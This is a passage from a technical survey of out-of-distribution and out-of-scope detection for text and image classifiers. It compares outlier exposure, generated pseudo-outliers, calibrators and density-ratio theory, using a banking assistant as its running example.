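When a detector's recall falls on new kinds of outliers, it is hard to tell what the detector has learned. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, investigated this with handwritten digits in seven colours. An image was in-distribution if the digit was red or was a one of any colour. They trained a binary classifier to separate these images from blue outliers, such as a blue zero, and tested it on outliers of every colour. Its AUROC was 75%, compared with 98% for the same kind of classifier when its training outliers were handwritten letters in all seven colours.

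Liznerski and colleagues trained a second network to alter an outlier as little as possible until the classifier accepted it, in order to see what the classifier had learned. If the classifier had learned the right rule, the altered image should be a red digit or a one. The blue zero turned into something close to that, but a cyan five and a yellow eight did not, which suggests that the classifier accepted the altered versions of those two for reasons unrelated to the rule. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that the classifier was biased towards treating blue as the sign of an outlier.

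The fall from 98% to 75% shows that a narrow set of outliers did worse than a broad one. The blue-only classifier may still have been about as good as a detector trained without outliers, since Deep SVDD, which was trained that way, averaged 77% over seven tasks with the coloured digits.

### Out-of-scope queries in 2019

Larson and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on CLINC150 with an extra class for out-of-scope queries. It caught only 40% of these queries when its training data included 100 outliers, and 59% when it included 250.

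These figures do involve new kinds of outlier. Larson and colleagues split the out-of-scope queries by the prompt given to the writers, so queries from one prompt never appeared in both training and testing. But they did not report recall on unseen queries from the training prompts. The low figures could therefore come from unfamiliar topics or from having so few outliers.

The balance between the classes also affects recall on outliers. When Larson and colleagues halved the number of supported training queries and kept the same 100 outliers, the recall of FastText, a simple classifier that averages word vectors, rose from 9.7% to 23.2%.

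This makes their Wikipedia experiment hard to interpret. They wanted to train a binary detector, but they had 15,000 supported queries and only 250 outliers. To correct the imbalance, they tried cutting the supported queries to 1,000, and separately tried keeping all 15,000 and adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the outliers. The table shows recall on out-of-scope queries for both versions, and for a classifier with an extra class for outliers, trained on the 15,000 queries and the 250 outliers.

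| Classifier | Binary, 1,000 ID queries | Binary, 15,000 ID queries plus Wikipedia | Extra class, 15,000 ID queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46.5% | 40.4% | 59.2% |
| MLP (small network on sentence embeddings) | 52.8% | 32.4% | 53.9% |
| CNN (network on word vectors) | 25.6% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| SVM (linear model on word counts) | 32.2% | 37.7% | 29.8% |
| FastText | 22.7% | 31.4% | 32.2% |

Compared with cutting the supported queries, adding Wikipedia lowered recall for BERT and the MLP and raised it for the other three. But the number of ID queries, the ratio of ID queries to outliers, and the source of most of the outliers all changed at once.

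If BERT learned to recognise encyclopedia prose by its style, the Wikipedia sentences would be irrelevant to anything that reads like a chat message, and only the 250 original outliers would count against the ID queries. There are 4 ID queries per original outlier in the smaller training set and 60 in the larger. The higher this ratio, the stronger the evidence must be before an ideal detector rejects a query. This alone could lower recall, even if BERT learned nothing false from the Wikipedia sentences.

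Accuracy on supported queries rose from 94.4% to 96.0% for BERT and from 90.1% to 92.9% for the MLP, as it would if both had simply become more reluctant to reject queries. The CNN and the SVM improved in both accuracy and recall. They may have gained from the extra vocabulary, since an SVM that counts words can learn from Wikipedia that "glacier" never appears in a supported query. But they also had 14,000 more ID queries to learn from.

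The extra-class column is a closer comparison because it uses the same ID queries and the same 250 outliers, without Wikipedia. The Wikipedia detectors scored 19 points lower than the extra-class versions for BERT and 22 lower for the MLP, but about 6 higher for the CNN and 8 higher for the SVM. The method also differs, because a classifier with an extra class rejects a query whenever the 151st probability is the largest, even if it is well below 50%. Isolating the effect of Wikipedia would require training a binary detector on the 15,000 queries and 250 outliers alone, then comparing it with the Wikipedia version at the same false-alarm rate. The 2019 results don't include that comparison.

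### Out-of-scope queries now

Fine-tuning a classifier on the same 250 outliers works about as well now as it did in 2019. The RoBERTa classifier that Rodrigues and Vas trained in 2026 had a recall of 58%, almost the same as BERT's in 2019, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 86% with no training outliers.

Part of that gap may come from the threshold. Rodrigues and Vas's figures imply that Haiku wrongly rejected about 3.5% of supported queries and RoBERTa about 0.2%. RoBERTa would have caught more outliers if it had also been set to reject 3.5%, though the paper doesn't report how many. Haiku also took about a second per query and RoBERTa 2.4 milliseconds, so the smaller model might still suit a busy service better.

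*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports that every language model it tested was better at out-of-scope detection when given fewer intents to choose from.

Some recent scores on CLINC150 are much higher but measure something different. Xu and colleagues treated a quarter of the intents as known and the rest as outliers, and report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 95.0% on the outliers. If about three quarters of the test queries were outliers, a detector that labeled every query an outlier would have an F1 score of about 86%. With three quarters of the intents known, their score was 87.1%.

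### When outliers from the wrong source help

The best evidence that one source of outliers can help with another comes from question answering. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a BERT model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to answer each question by picking out a phrase from the passage. The model answered about 80% of new SQuAD questions correctly but did much worse on five other datasets, which included questions about news stories and trivia questions paired with web snippets.

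Kamath and colleagues wanted the model to decline to answer when it would probably be wrong. They trained a *calibrator*, a small separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Half of its training examples came from SQuAD and half from one other dataset, the "known" source. They then tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and a third dataset, the "unknown" source. The five other datasets give 20 pairs of known and unknown sources, and the table shows averages over all 20. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system can answer while keeping a given accuracy on those answers.

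| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, with the known source added to the model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known source | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible for the original model | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Most of the improvement over the top probability came from having a calibrator at all. Examples from the known source added 2.4 points at 80% accuracy and 2.7 at 90%. These gains are small, but they are measured against a calibrator trained on the same amount of data without such examples, which is the comparison a developer needs.

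Kamath and colleagues also trained the calibrator on outliers from the same source used in testing. They measured the result by the area under a curve of error rate against coverage, where lower is better. The calibrator trained on SQuAD alone scored 19.27. Adding outliers from a different source lowered the score to 18.47, and adding outliers from the test source lowered it to 17.87. Outliers from a different source therefore gave more than half the benefit of outliers from the test source.

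The benefit varied by source. TriviaQA and SearchQA, whose passages are both web snippets, helped each other the most, and NewsQA helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The calibrator beat the model's top probability on all 20 pairs. But Kamath and colleagues do not compare it pair by pair with the calibrator trained only on SQuAD, so some sources may have made results worse without this showing in the average.

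The calibrator's task also differs from OOD detection, which probably makes what it learns easier to transfer. The calibrator should accept an OOD question if the model can answer it, and the model answered 40% to 50% of the questions correctly in most of the other datasets. The calibrator's only inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities, so it can't learn that news vocabulary marks an outlier.

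Training on news stories and trivia did not prepare the calibrator for near outliers, which resemble ID text. A later version of SQuAD adds questions that the passage doesn't answer, written to resemble the answerable ones. When used to separate the two kinds, the calibrator scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the more common response.

The source of the outliers hardly mattered in one experiment on intent detection. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) describes a detector trained on CLINC150 with outliers from one of three sources: banking queries, programming questions, or half a million sentences from Wikipedia passages and reviews. The paper calls the detector's performance "insensitive" to the choice. However, the detector was also trained on artificial outliers made from the in-distribution data, whichever source was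 used, and these may account for most of its performance.

### What predicts harm or benefit

The calibrator's seven inputs suggest that a detector generalises better when it has no information about the kind of outlier. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested this idea with image classifiers. Using scores derived from the classifier's internal features, they fitted detectors on several OOD datasets and measured AUROC on one they had left out. For comparison, they also fitted each detector on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half, and they included a reference score that uses no outliers.

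| What the detector sees | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score, no outliers | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| 13 summary numbers | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| All internal features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

A simple linear detector that used all the internal features did very well on the OOD datasets it had trained on. On a new dataset, it was 2.5 points better than the reference for ImageNet and 6.1 points worse for CIFAR-100. The 13 summary numbers measure how far an image is from the known classes but don't identify the nearest class. Detectors that used them gained less on outliers like those they had trained on, but lost much less on new kinds.

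Lee and Kang checked that the number of inputs did not explain the size of the gap. Thirteen random combinations of the internal features, which carry information about the nearest class, produced a gap several times as large. The gap also shrank as they added more OOD datasets to the training. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) shows that more varied training outliers also lower the theoretical upper bound on a detector's error.

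Choosing a single constant on one OOD dataset did not reduce performance on others. For a bank, this suggests that a small, skewed set of outliers is safer for setting a threshold than for training a whole network.

Suppose the bank's mortgage outliers all lie close to the transfer intent. A detector that receives the nearest intent as input can learn to treat anything near transfers as a likely outlier. This catches mortgage questions, but it doesn't help with questions about football and may cause the detector to reject real transfers.

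Training on outliers is most likely to hurt detection when the training outliers are all of one kind and close to the ID data, the later outliers are unlike them, and the detector can use any feature that separates its training data. The losses are largest on kinds that an ID-only detector already catches, such as boots. Training on outliers is most likely to help when the later outliers resemble the training ones, when the training outliers are of several kinds, or when the detector's inputs are only general signs of unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues found a similar limit with images. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their benchmarks but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from the photographs used in training.

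The clear cases where training on outliers made a detector worse than training without them come from images and radio signals. For text, the question-answering results show a modest benefit on average, and the 2019 intent results are too confounded to show whether outliers helped or hurt. Text detectors may also be less vulnerable because they usually start from a pretrained language model that already separates far outliers well.

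A bank whose only training outliers are mortgage questions could also run an ID-only detector and reject a message if either detector does. At the same thresholds, the pair would catch at least as many outliers of every kind as the better of the two. If each detector rejects 2.5% of supported requests, together they reject at most 5%. But each then has a stricter limit on false alarms than it would have alone, so it catches somewhat fewer outliers.

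## Can large, varied or generated outlier sets solve the problem?

Instead of running a second detector, the bank could add more kinds of outlier to its mortgage questions. It will never have every kind or get the proportions right. The best reply to this objection is that it may not need to, because the training outliers only have to be varied enough for the detector to learn a tight boundary around banking requests.

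The invented example with money words and requests shows how this could work. Suppose a third outlier set has equal numbers of texts that are only requests, texts that only contain money words, and texts with neither feature. No real source has these proportions. The ideal detector trained on this set accepts only texts with both features:

| Training outliers | User outliers caught | ID text rejected |
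|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 10% | 10% |
| User messages | 88% | 20% |
| Equal thirds | 90% | 28% |

On an even mix of ID text and user outliers, a detector trained with the equal set has an error rate of 19%, compared with 16% for a perfect sample of user messages and 50% for Wikipedia. So a varied set can do nearly as well as a representative one, though it makes the detector reject more messages from genuine customers.

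Two yes-or-no features produce only four kinds of text, which a small outlier set can cover. Twenty would produce over a million, so a real detector has to generalise from the kinds it was trained on to the rest, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues designed outlier exposure on the assumption that a large outlier set would solve the problem. They train on an *auxiliary outlier set*, an existing corpus that isn't meant to match future OOD text, and test on outliers from other sources.

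The confidence penalty in their loss acts on each of the classifier's raw scores. Its derivative with respect to the score of category $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial H(\mathcal{U};p)}{\partial f_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

Training therefore lowers any score whose probability is above $1/K$ and raises the others. The toy assistant gave the sports question a 94% probability of being about a balance. The derivative is 0.60 for "balance", −0.29 for "transfer" and −0.32 for "lost card", so training mostly lowers the "balance" score.

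Lowering the "balance" score for "how are my sports teams doing" weakens whatever raised it, which may have been the words "how" and "my". Real balance requests also contain those words, and the ordinary classification loss pushes their "balance" score back up. To keep the score low for the sports question and high for the balance requests, the network must rely on something that the requests have and the question lacks, such as "account". Each new kind of outlier can remove another false cue.

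Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on three text classifiers. One sorted posts from 20 Newsgroups by topic, one sorted questions from the TREC dataset into 50 types, and one judged the sentiment of film reviews from SST. They trained each classifier normally, then fine-tuned a copy using sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as outliers. The test outliers came from ten other corpora. The false-alarm rates below are for a threshold that catches 90% of outliers.

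| ID data | False alarms, no outliers | False alarms, outlier exposure | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Wikipedia is plainly not a representative sample of emails, blogs and restaurant reviews, yet training on it helped with all of them.

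The method also worked for density estimation. Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models on news text, then fine-tuned them to assign equal probability to every possible next word in Wikipedia text. This cut a word-level model's false-alarm rate on five kinds of web text from 48.5% to 1.0%. A letter-level model's rate fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%.

All the text classifiers were small recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. A pretrained language model already separates far outliers almost perfectly without any training outliers, so it has much less room to improve on this kind of test. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019) reports further improvement on text from changing the loss. The new loss measures the distance from the uniform distribution differently and keeps the classifier's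 average confidence on ID text close to its accuracy.

### How far away were the test outliers?

The ten test corpora were image captions in two styles, film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp, text from a translation benchmark, and five kinds of web text: answers, emails, newsgroup posts, product reviews and blogs. Nearly all of them are far from the ID data. TREC, for example, contains only questions, while most of the test corpora, like Wikipedia, consist mainly of statements. A classifier could do very well on that test just by learning to recognise questions, much as the Wikipedia detector in the invented example checked only for requests.

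The SST results have a different problem, which is that IMDB reviews aren't outliers for a film-review classifier under the label-set definition. In the breakdown by corpus, outlier exposure cut the false-alarm rate on this pair from 83.1% to 32.6%, so the classifier got better at rejecting reviews it might have classified correctly. Two more of the ten corpora also consist of reviews.

None of the text experiments used unseen classes from the same domain as the ID data. Some of the image experiments come closer. One classifier was trained on 365 types of scene and had to detect 69 others. Outlier exposure left its false-alarm rate at 95% recall almost unchanged (87.3% before, 87.5% after). When CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, was the ID data and the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were the outliers, outlier exposure raised the AUROC only from 75.4% to 75.7%. But it raised the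 AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3% when the two datasets were swapped, so it sometimes helps with near outliers too.

### Size, variety and closeness

In their experiments with small images, Hendrycks and colleagues had 80 million images to use as outliers, but 50,000 of them worked almost as well.

Variety mattered more, up to a point. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes averaged 78.5% for the area under its precision-recall curve, where guessing would give about 17%. Thirty classes raised this to 85.1% and fifty to 85.3%, after which more classes made little difference. For film reviews, the choice of corpus hardly mattered. Old books from Project Gutenberg gave an AUROC of 90.1%, and Wikipedia gave 89.3%.

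Closeness to the ID data also helped. Hendrycks and colleagues significantly improved detection of OOD text by preprocessing the outliers to look more like the ID text. Without this step, the network could use easy cues to tell the two apart. But outliers can also be too hard. Giving difficult outliers more weight in an image experiment made the detector better at the hardest anomalies and slightly worse at random noise.

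Feng and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing Out-Of-Domain Utterance Detection with Data Augmentation Based on Word Embeddings*, measured the effect of variety on text directly. They worked for a company that hosts chatbots for many businesses, so they couldn't tailor outliers to each one. Instead they drew random samples from a pool of 10,000 artificially generated sentences, and measured how spread out each sample was by the average similarity between its words:

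$$\text{MPCS} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the embeddings of the sample's $n$ distinct words, and the cosine is close to 1 for words with similar meanings. A lower value means a more varied sample. For each of four ID datasets, Feng and Lin trained 30 classifiers, each on a different outlier sample of the same size, and split the runs into those with more and less varied outliers. They tested the classifiers on 100,000 sentences from another source.

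| ID data | Training outliers | Outliers accepted, less varied samples | Outliers accepted, more varied samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to play music | 300 | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| Programming questions | 500 | 17.0% | 14.4% |
| Searches for creative works | 1,000 | 35.4% | 34.4% |
| Searches for film screenings | 1,000 | 23.3% | 21.3% |

The more varied samples did better every time, but they removed only 3% to 15% of the errors. All the samples came from the same pool, so a more varied one could cover the pool's topics more evenly but couldn't add a topic the pool lacked. The measure of variety also ignores the ID data, as Feng and Lin acknowledge, so a bank's outlier set could score as very varied without including any questions about mortgages.

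### How to make outliers

Unsupported requests that look like supported ones, such as mortgage questions, are rare in Wikipedia and expensive to label in live traffic. Many researchers therefore train on artificial examples, called *pseudo-OOD text*, which they make in four main ways.

The simplest way to generate outliers is to alter ID text. For example, a program could turn "move £50 to savings" into "move the sofa to savings" by replacing some of the words. More refined versions use a language model to choose the replacements.

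Another method skips text altogether and works on the classifier's internal representations, as described in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*. BERT turns each message into a list of 768 numbers. The method picks two messages with different intents, whose representations are $h_\alpha$ and $h_\beta$, draws a random number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and computes

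$$h_{\text{outlier}} = \theta h_\beta + (1-\theta) h_\alpha$$

It then labels the result as an outlier. With $\theta = 0.5$, combining a balance request and a transfer request gives the point halfway between them, which probably corresponds to no sentence anyone would write. As $\theta$ approaches 0 or 1, the outlier gets closer to a real message and harder to distinguish from it.

Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, train a generator to write outliers that look like ID text but fit no intent. Training goes as follows:

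1. An encoder learns to compress each ID message into a list of numbers, called its code, from which a decoder can reconstruct the message.
2. A generator turns random noise into fake codes, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these from real ones. The generator learns to fool it, so that its codes decode into text that resembles ID messages.
3. An auxiliary classifier learns to predict the intent of reconstructed messages. The generator also learns to make this classifier as uncertain as possible.

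The second and third steps have opposing effects. Together they should produce hard outliers such as Zheng and colleagues' example, "turn on the Bluetooth please" for a phone that has no Bluetooth.

The fourth method is to ask a language model to write the outliers. Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, gave GPT-3 a list of the known categories and asked it to continue the list. They pooled the answers from five attempts, then used a thesaurus to remove synonyms of known categories, such as "happiness" when "joy" was already on the list. For each outlier, they picked a new category at random, showed a smaller model, GPT-J, one example from each known category, and had it write an example of the new one. They generated 100,000 outliers this way. For the bank, GPT-3 might add "mortgage enquiry" to the list, and GPT-J would write a mortgage enquiry in the style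 of a customer's message.

### Do artificial outliers work better than borrowed ones?

Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, compared several of these methods using BERT. Lang and Zheng also object to collected outliers in the survey they led. The detectors were trained on three quarters of the intents in a dataset and had to reject the rest, so most of the test outliers were near OOD. In the banking dataset, for example, all the unseen intents are about banking.

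The table gives F1 scores on the outliers. The first row is for a detector that rejects every message, with scores calculated from the sizes of the test sets. The second is for a detector that learns a boundary around each known intent without using outliers in training. The detectors in the remaining rows use the same kind of boundary and add a class for outliers.

| Training outliers | CLINC150 | Programming questions | Banking |
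|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| None | 83.9% | 73.9% | 66.5% |
| Sentences from other corpora | 47.0% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Adversarial generation | 7.5% | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| Altered phrases | 85.9% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Mixed representations | 87.2% | 73.6% | 65.6% |

Sentences from other corpora worked well for Hendrycks and colleagues but were nearly useless here. The detector trained on them had an F1 score of 8.0%, which means it caught about 4% of unseen banking intents if almost everything it rejected was an outlier. It also did much worse than the detector trained without outliers. This is some evidence that a badly chosen outlier set can do harm with text as well as images. It isn't conclusive, because Lang and colleagues ran the detector trained without outliers using its authors' code, so the two detectors may differ in other ways.

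Altering phrases and mixing representations worked far better than borrowing text, but the best result in each column is only about 1 to 5 points above the detector trained without outliers. The detectors' ability to recognize unseen intents evidently comes mostly from the ID data.

Mixing also explains why the source of the borrowed outliers hardly mattered in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*. With three quarters of the CLINC150 intents known, the detector's F1 score was 48.3% with borrowed sentences alone, 80.4% with mixed representations alone and 86.3% with both. Most of the performance came from the mixed outliers, but adding borrowed sentences still helped. A mixture always lies on a line between two known intents, so borrowed sentences may help by filling some of the space beyond those intents.

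Adversarial generation did badly in the comparison by Lang and colleagues, but Zheng and colleagues had better results when they trained the classifier to be less confident on generated text instead of treating that text as an extra class. They tested on the out-of-scope queries in CLINC150 and on Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. For Bixby they held out 310 of 1,310 intents at random, so many outliers closely resembled supported requests. They also tested the Bixby classifier on small talk and nonsense from user logs. The table gives the AUROC.

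| Training outliers | Out-of-scope queries | Held-out Bixby intents | Small talk and nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 72.7% | 88.4% |
| ID text with random words replaced | 94.0% | 73.2% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial generation | 95.4% | 73.8% | 98.5% |
| Unlabelled messages | 93.5% | 33.7% | 92.8% |

Zheng and colleagues designed their generated outliers to resemble supported requests, yet these outliers barely helped with held-out intents. They helped a lot with small talk, but crude random replacement gave most of that gain with much less effort.

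The last row shows the risk for a bank of using its logs as outliers without labelling them. The Bixby logs contained many supported requests, so a classifier that treated every logged message as an outlier learned to assign low confidence to legitimate ones. It then ranked held-out intents as more familiar than supported requests, which is worse than guessing. But when Zheng and colleagues used the logs only to train the encoder, decoder and discriminator, the AUROC on held-out intents rose from 73.8% to 75.9%.

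Prompting a language model produced larger gains on unseen classes. Xu and colleagues held out categories from four datasets of questions, news stories, tweets and relations between people or organisations. Their method raised the AUROC by an average of 5.5 points over the best earlier method they tested. They also measured how accurate a classifier remains as it answers more of its inputs, counting any answer to an outlier as wrong. The best earlier method by that measure was the one Zhou and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to collecting outliers, and generated outliers beat it by 2.3 points.

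The two models that generated these outliers are now very old, and a current model would probably generate better ones. Xu and colleagues found that on some datasets only a large enough model could generate useful examples. To keep the test fair, they also removed any generated category that matched a held-out one, but a real developer could keep a category that matched by chance.

### When a generated outlier is really in-distribution

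A program that alters "move £50 to savings" might produce "put £50 in savings", which is still a transfer request, and label it as an outlier. Lang and colleagues asked crowd workers to check 1,000 outliers that a phrase-altering method had produced, and up to 39% still expressed a known intent. Making outliers that lie close to ID text brings this risk of mislabelling. It rarely happens with Wikipedia sentences because they are much further from ID text.

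The formula for the ideal detector shows how much damage these mistakes could do. Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of the pseudo-outliers follow the same distribution as ID text, and the training set has $\rho$ pseudo-outliers for each ID text. For a genuine ID text, the best possible output is then at most

$$p(i|x) \leq \frac{1}{1 + \rho\epsilon}$$

When 39% of the pseudo-outliers are actually ID and the training set has equal numbers of pseudo-outliers and ID texts, the detector can never give a typical genuine request more than a 72% probability of being ID. With four pseudo-outliers per ID text, the limit falls to 39%, and a detector with a 50% threshold would turn away most customers.

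This may be why using too many mixed representations lowers accuracy. In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, accuracy was stable over a wide range of outlier counts but fell sharply with 5,000 mixed outliers to 100 ID texts. At that ratio, the limit would fall to 50% if only 2% of the outliers were mislabeled. The paper gives a similar explanation, that some mixtures fall inside known classes.

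The confidence penalty in outlier exposure is especially sensitive to such errors because it trains the classifier to be maximally uncertain about every outlier. When Xu and colleagues used it with their generated text, accuracy on the known question types in a version of TREC fell from 96.6% to 71.3%, though the average drop on the other three datasets was only 0.6 points. With real examples of the held-out classes, the same penalty lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and detected outliers better than their own loss function did, so the generated labels caused the large drop.

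Xu and colleagues' loss asks for less. Let $c(x)$ be the classifier's highest probability for a text. For each pair of an ID text $x$ and a generated outlier $x'$, the penalty is

$$\max\left(0,\; c(x') - c(x)\right)$$

If the classifier is 90% confident about a balance request and 70% confident about an outlier, the penalty is zero, whereas outlier exposure would keep pushing the 70% down. If it is only 60% confident about the balance request, the penalty is 0.1. The classifier can therefore stay fairly confident about a generated "outlier" that is really a transfer request. Training with this loss lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on any dataset.

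Lang and colleagues keep the extra class but change the labels. They place every ID text and pseudo-outlier in an embedding space and give each pseudo-outlier a *soft label*, which divides its probability among the categories. The original "outlier" label makes up 11% of the soft label, and the other 89% is an average of all the texts' labels, with the nearest texts weighted most. Suppose that in the average for the pseudo-outlier "put £50 in savings", transfer requests have 60% of the weight and other pseudo-outliers have 40%. Its soft label is then 53% transfer and 47% outlier. Two copies of the classifier's final layers then refine these labels, each trained partly on the other's predictions.

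When three quarters of the intents were known, soft labels raised the F1 score with mixed representations from 65.6% to 72.6% on the banking dataset and by one or two points on the other datasets. With altered phrases, soft labels raised the score slightly on CLINC150 but lowered it from 72.0% to 69.0% on banking and from 75.2% to 73.8% on programming questions.

Soft labelling relies on the assumption that texts close together in the embedding space usually have the same label. This assumption is least reliable for the outliers that are hardest to detect. Most neighbours of "What's my balance at my other bank" are balance requests, so this method would label it mostly as a balance request, although the assistant can't answer it.

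### A theory of adding random outliers to known ones

Some researchers generate outliers without trying to imitate real ones. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a few known kinds of anomaly with random points scattered evenly over the whole input space, and proves that a neural network can learn from the combination.

They describe each input as $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. Let $h_1$ be the density of normal data and $h_-$ the density of the known anomalies. Adding random points to the anomalies gives the combined density

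$$h_2(x) = \tilde{s}\,h_-(x) + (1 - \tilde{s})$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the share of known anomalies in the mixture. The detector should accept $x$ if $h_1(x)/h_2(x)$ exceeds some threshold $\rho$.

Without the random points, the detector can accept almost anything that doesn't resemble a known anomaly. Lau and colleagues give the example of a clinic whose only known patients have high blood pressure. Someone with dangerously low blood pressure is unlike most healthy people but even less like the known patients, so the ratio is large and the detector classifies them as healthy. The random points stop $h_2$ from falling below $1 - \tilde{s}$, so where there are no known anomalies, the rule becomes "accept if $h_1(x) > \rho(1-\tilde{s})$", which is ordinary density estimation.

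The random points also make the ideal score easier to learn. If normal data and known anomalies occupy regions that touch but don't overlap, the ideal score jumps from 1 to −1 at the border, which a continuous function can't match. Under the conditions of the proof, adding random points makes the ideal score change gradually.

The main theorem bounds how much worse the trained network is than the best possible classifier. With high probability, the difference is at most of the order of

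$$\left(\frac{(\log n)^4}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha(q+1)}{d+\alpha(q+2)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in the smallest of the three groups (normal, known and random). The theorem assumes that the ideal score is smooth and that few inputs are ambiguous. $\alpha$ measures how smooth the score is, and a larger $q$ means fewer ambiguous inputs. No method can guarantee a faster rate under these assumptions, apart from the logarithm.

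For text, the guarantee is very weak. Lau and colleagues represent each text as an embedding of 384 numbers. If $\alpha$ and $q$ are both 1, the exponent is 2/387, or about 0.005. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound would take about $10^{58}$ times as many examples. Also, the "best possible classifier" in the theorem is the best one for known anomalies mixed with random points. If customers' outliers follow some other distribution, the theorem doesn't guarantee how well the network will detect them.

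The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Lau and colleagues found that adding random points to a plain neural classifier's training data improved its detection of 19 of 24 kinds of anomaly missing from training. Fourteen of the 24 were defects in photographs of manufactured goods, and only five were kinds of harmful text. Random points improved Deep SAD, the detector that lost recall on boots after training on shirts, on only nine of the 24.

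Random points can also drown out the known anomalies. The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting attacks on a computer network, where privilege escalation is the known kind of attack.

| Random points per real training example | Denial of service (unknown) | Probing (unknown) | Privilege escalation (known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.5% | 18.0% | 60.9% |
| 0.001 | 74.4% | 65.1% | 51.3% |
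| 1 | 79.3% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| 20 | 76.3% | 50.3% | 29.8% |

Random points are easy to generate, and adding just one for every thousand real examples more than doubled the scores on both unknown attacks. But a random point in a 384-dimensional embedding space probably resembles no sentence, so training on such points is unlikely to help a bank's detector much with text about mortgages.

### Who chooses the outliers?

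Generating outliers doesn't remove selection bias. The chance of selection, $\sigma(x)$ in the earlier formula, depends on the generator, and each method misses different kinds of outliers.

The generator that Zheng and colleagues trained could use only words from its ID training data. If it were trained on banking requests, it couldn't write a question about eggs unless one of those requests mentioned eggs. Outliers made by mixing representations lie between known intents, and those made by altering phrases usually keep most of the original sentence.

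A language model can produce a much wider range of outliers, but it produces some kinds more often than others. Xu and colleagues pooled several lists of new categories because any single list tended to concentrate on one narrow group. Asking for categories also favours outliers that fit neatly into one. Such a list would probably not include the radio and television speech that made up much of the smartwatch assistant's log, and a model trained before 2020 would probably not suggest questions about lockdowns.

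In Xu and colleagues' experiments, giving the generator the names of the held-out categories improved results only slightly, so GPT-3's guesses were nearly good enough for these datasets. Training on real examples of those categories worked much better. This suggests that the way the model wrote the examples hurt results more than its guesses about the categories did, at least when the unseen text formed neat categories.

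Generating outliers gives the bank control over the bias. Wikipedia has a limited supply of mortgage questions, but a language model can write a thousand more before launch, in the style of the bank's customers. Once real outliers arrive, the bank can compare them with the generated ones, generate the kinds that are missing, and replace the artificial examples with labelled messages as it collects them. Training with as few as 1,000 generated examples beat ordinary training on all four of Xu and colleagues' datasets, so the bank could generate new examples often.

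## Do detectors trained without labelled outliers avoid the problem?

If every set of outliers is skewed, the simplest remedy is to train without one, as many researchers have concluded. But an ID-only detector still needs a way to measure how much a message differs from a banking request, and the choice of measure matters a lot.

### Tight clusters

Zhou and colleagues start from RoBERTa, which turns each text $i$ into an embedding $h_i$. They fine-tune it on ID text with the usual classification loss plus a second loss, which pulls texts of the same category together and pushes different categories apart. Apart from a constant factor, the second loss for a batch of texts is

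$$\sum_i \left[\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \|h_i - h_p\|^2 + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n \in N(i)} \max\left(0,\; \xi - \|h_i - h_n\|^2\right)\right]$$

Here $P(i)$ contains the other texts in the same category as text $i$, and $N(i)$ contains the texts in other categories. A pair from different categories adds nothing to the loss once its squared distance exceeds the margin $\xi$. Zhou and colleagues set $\xi$ to the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same category in the batch.

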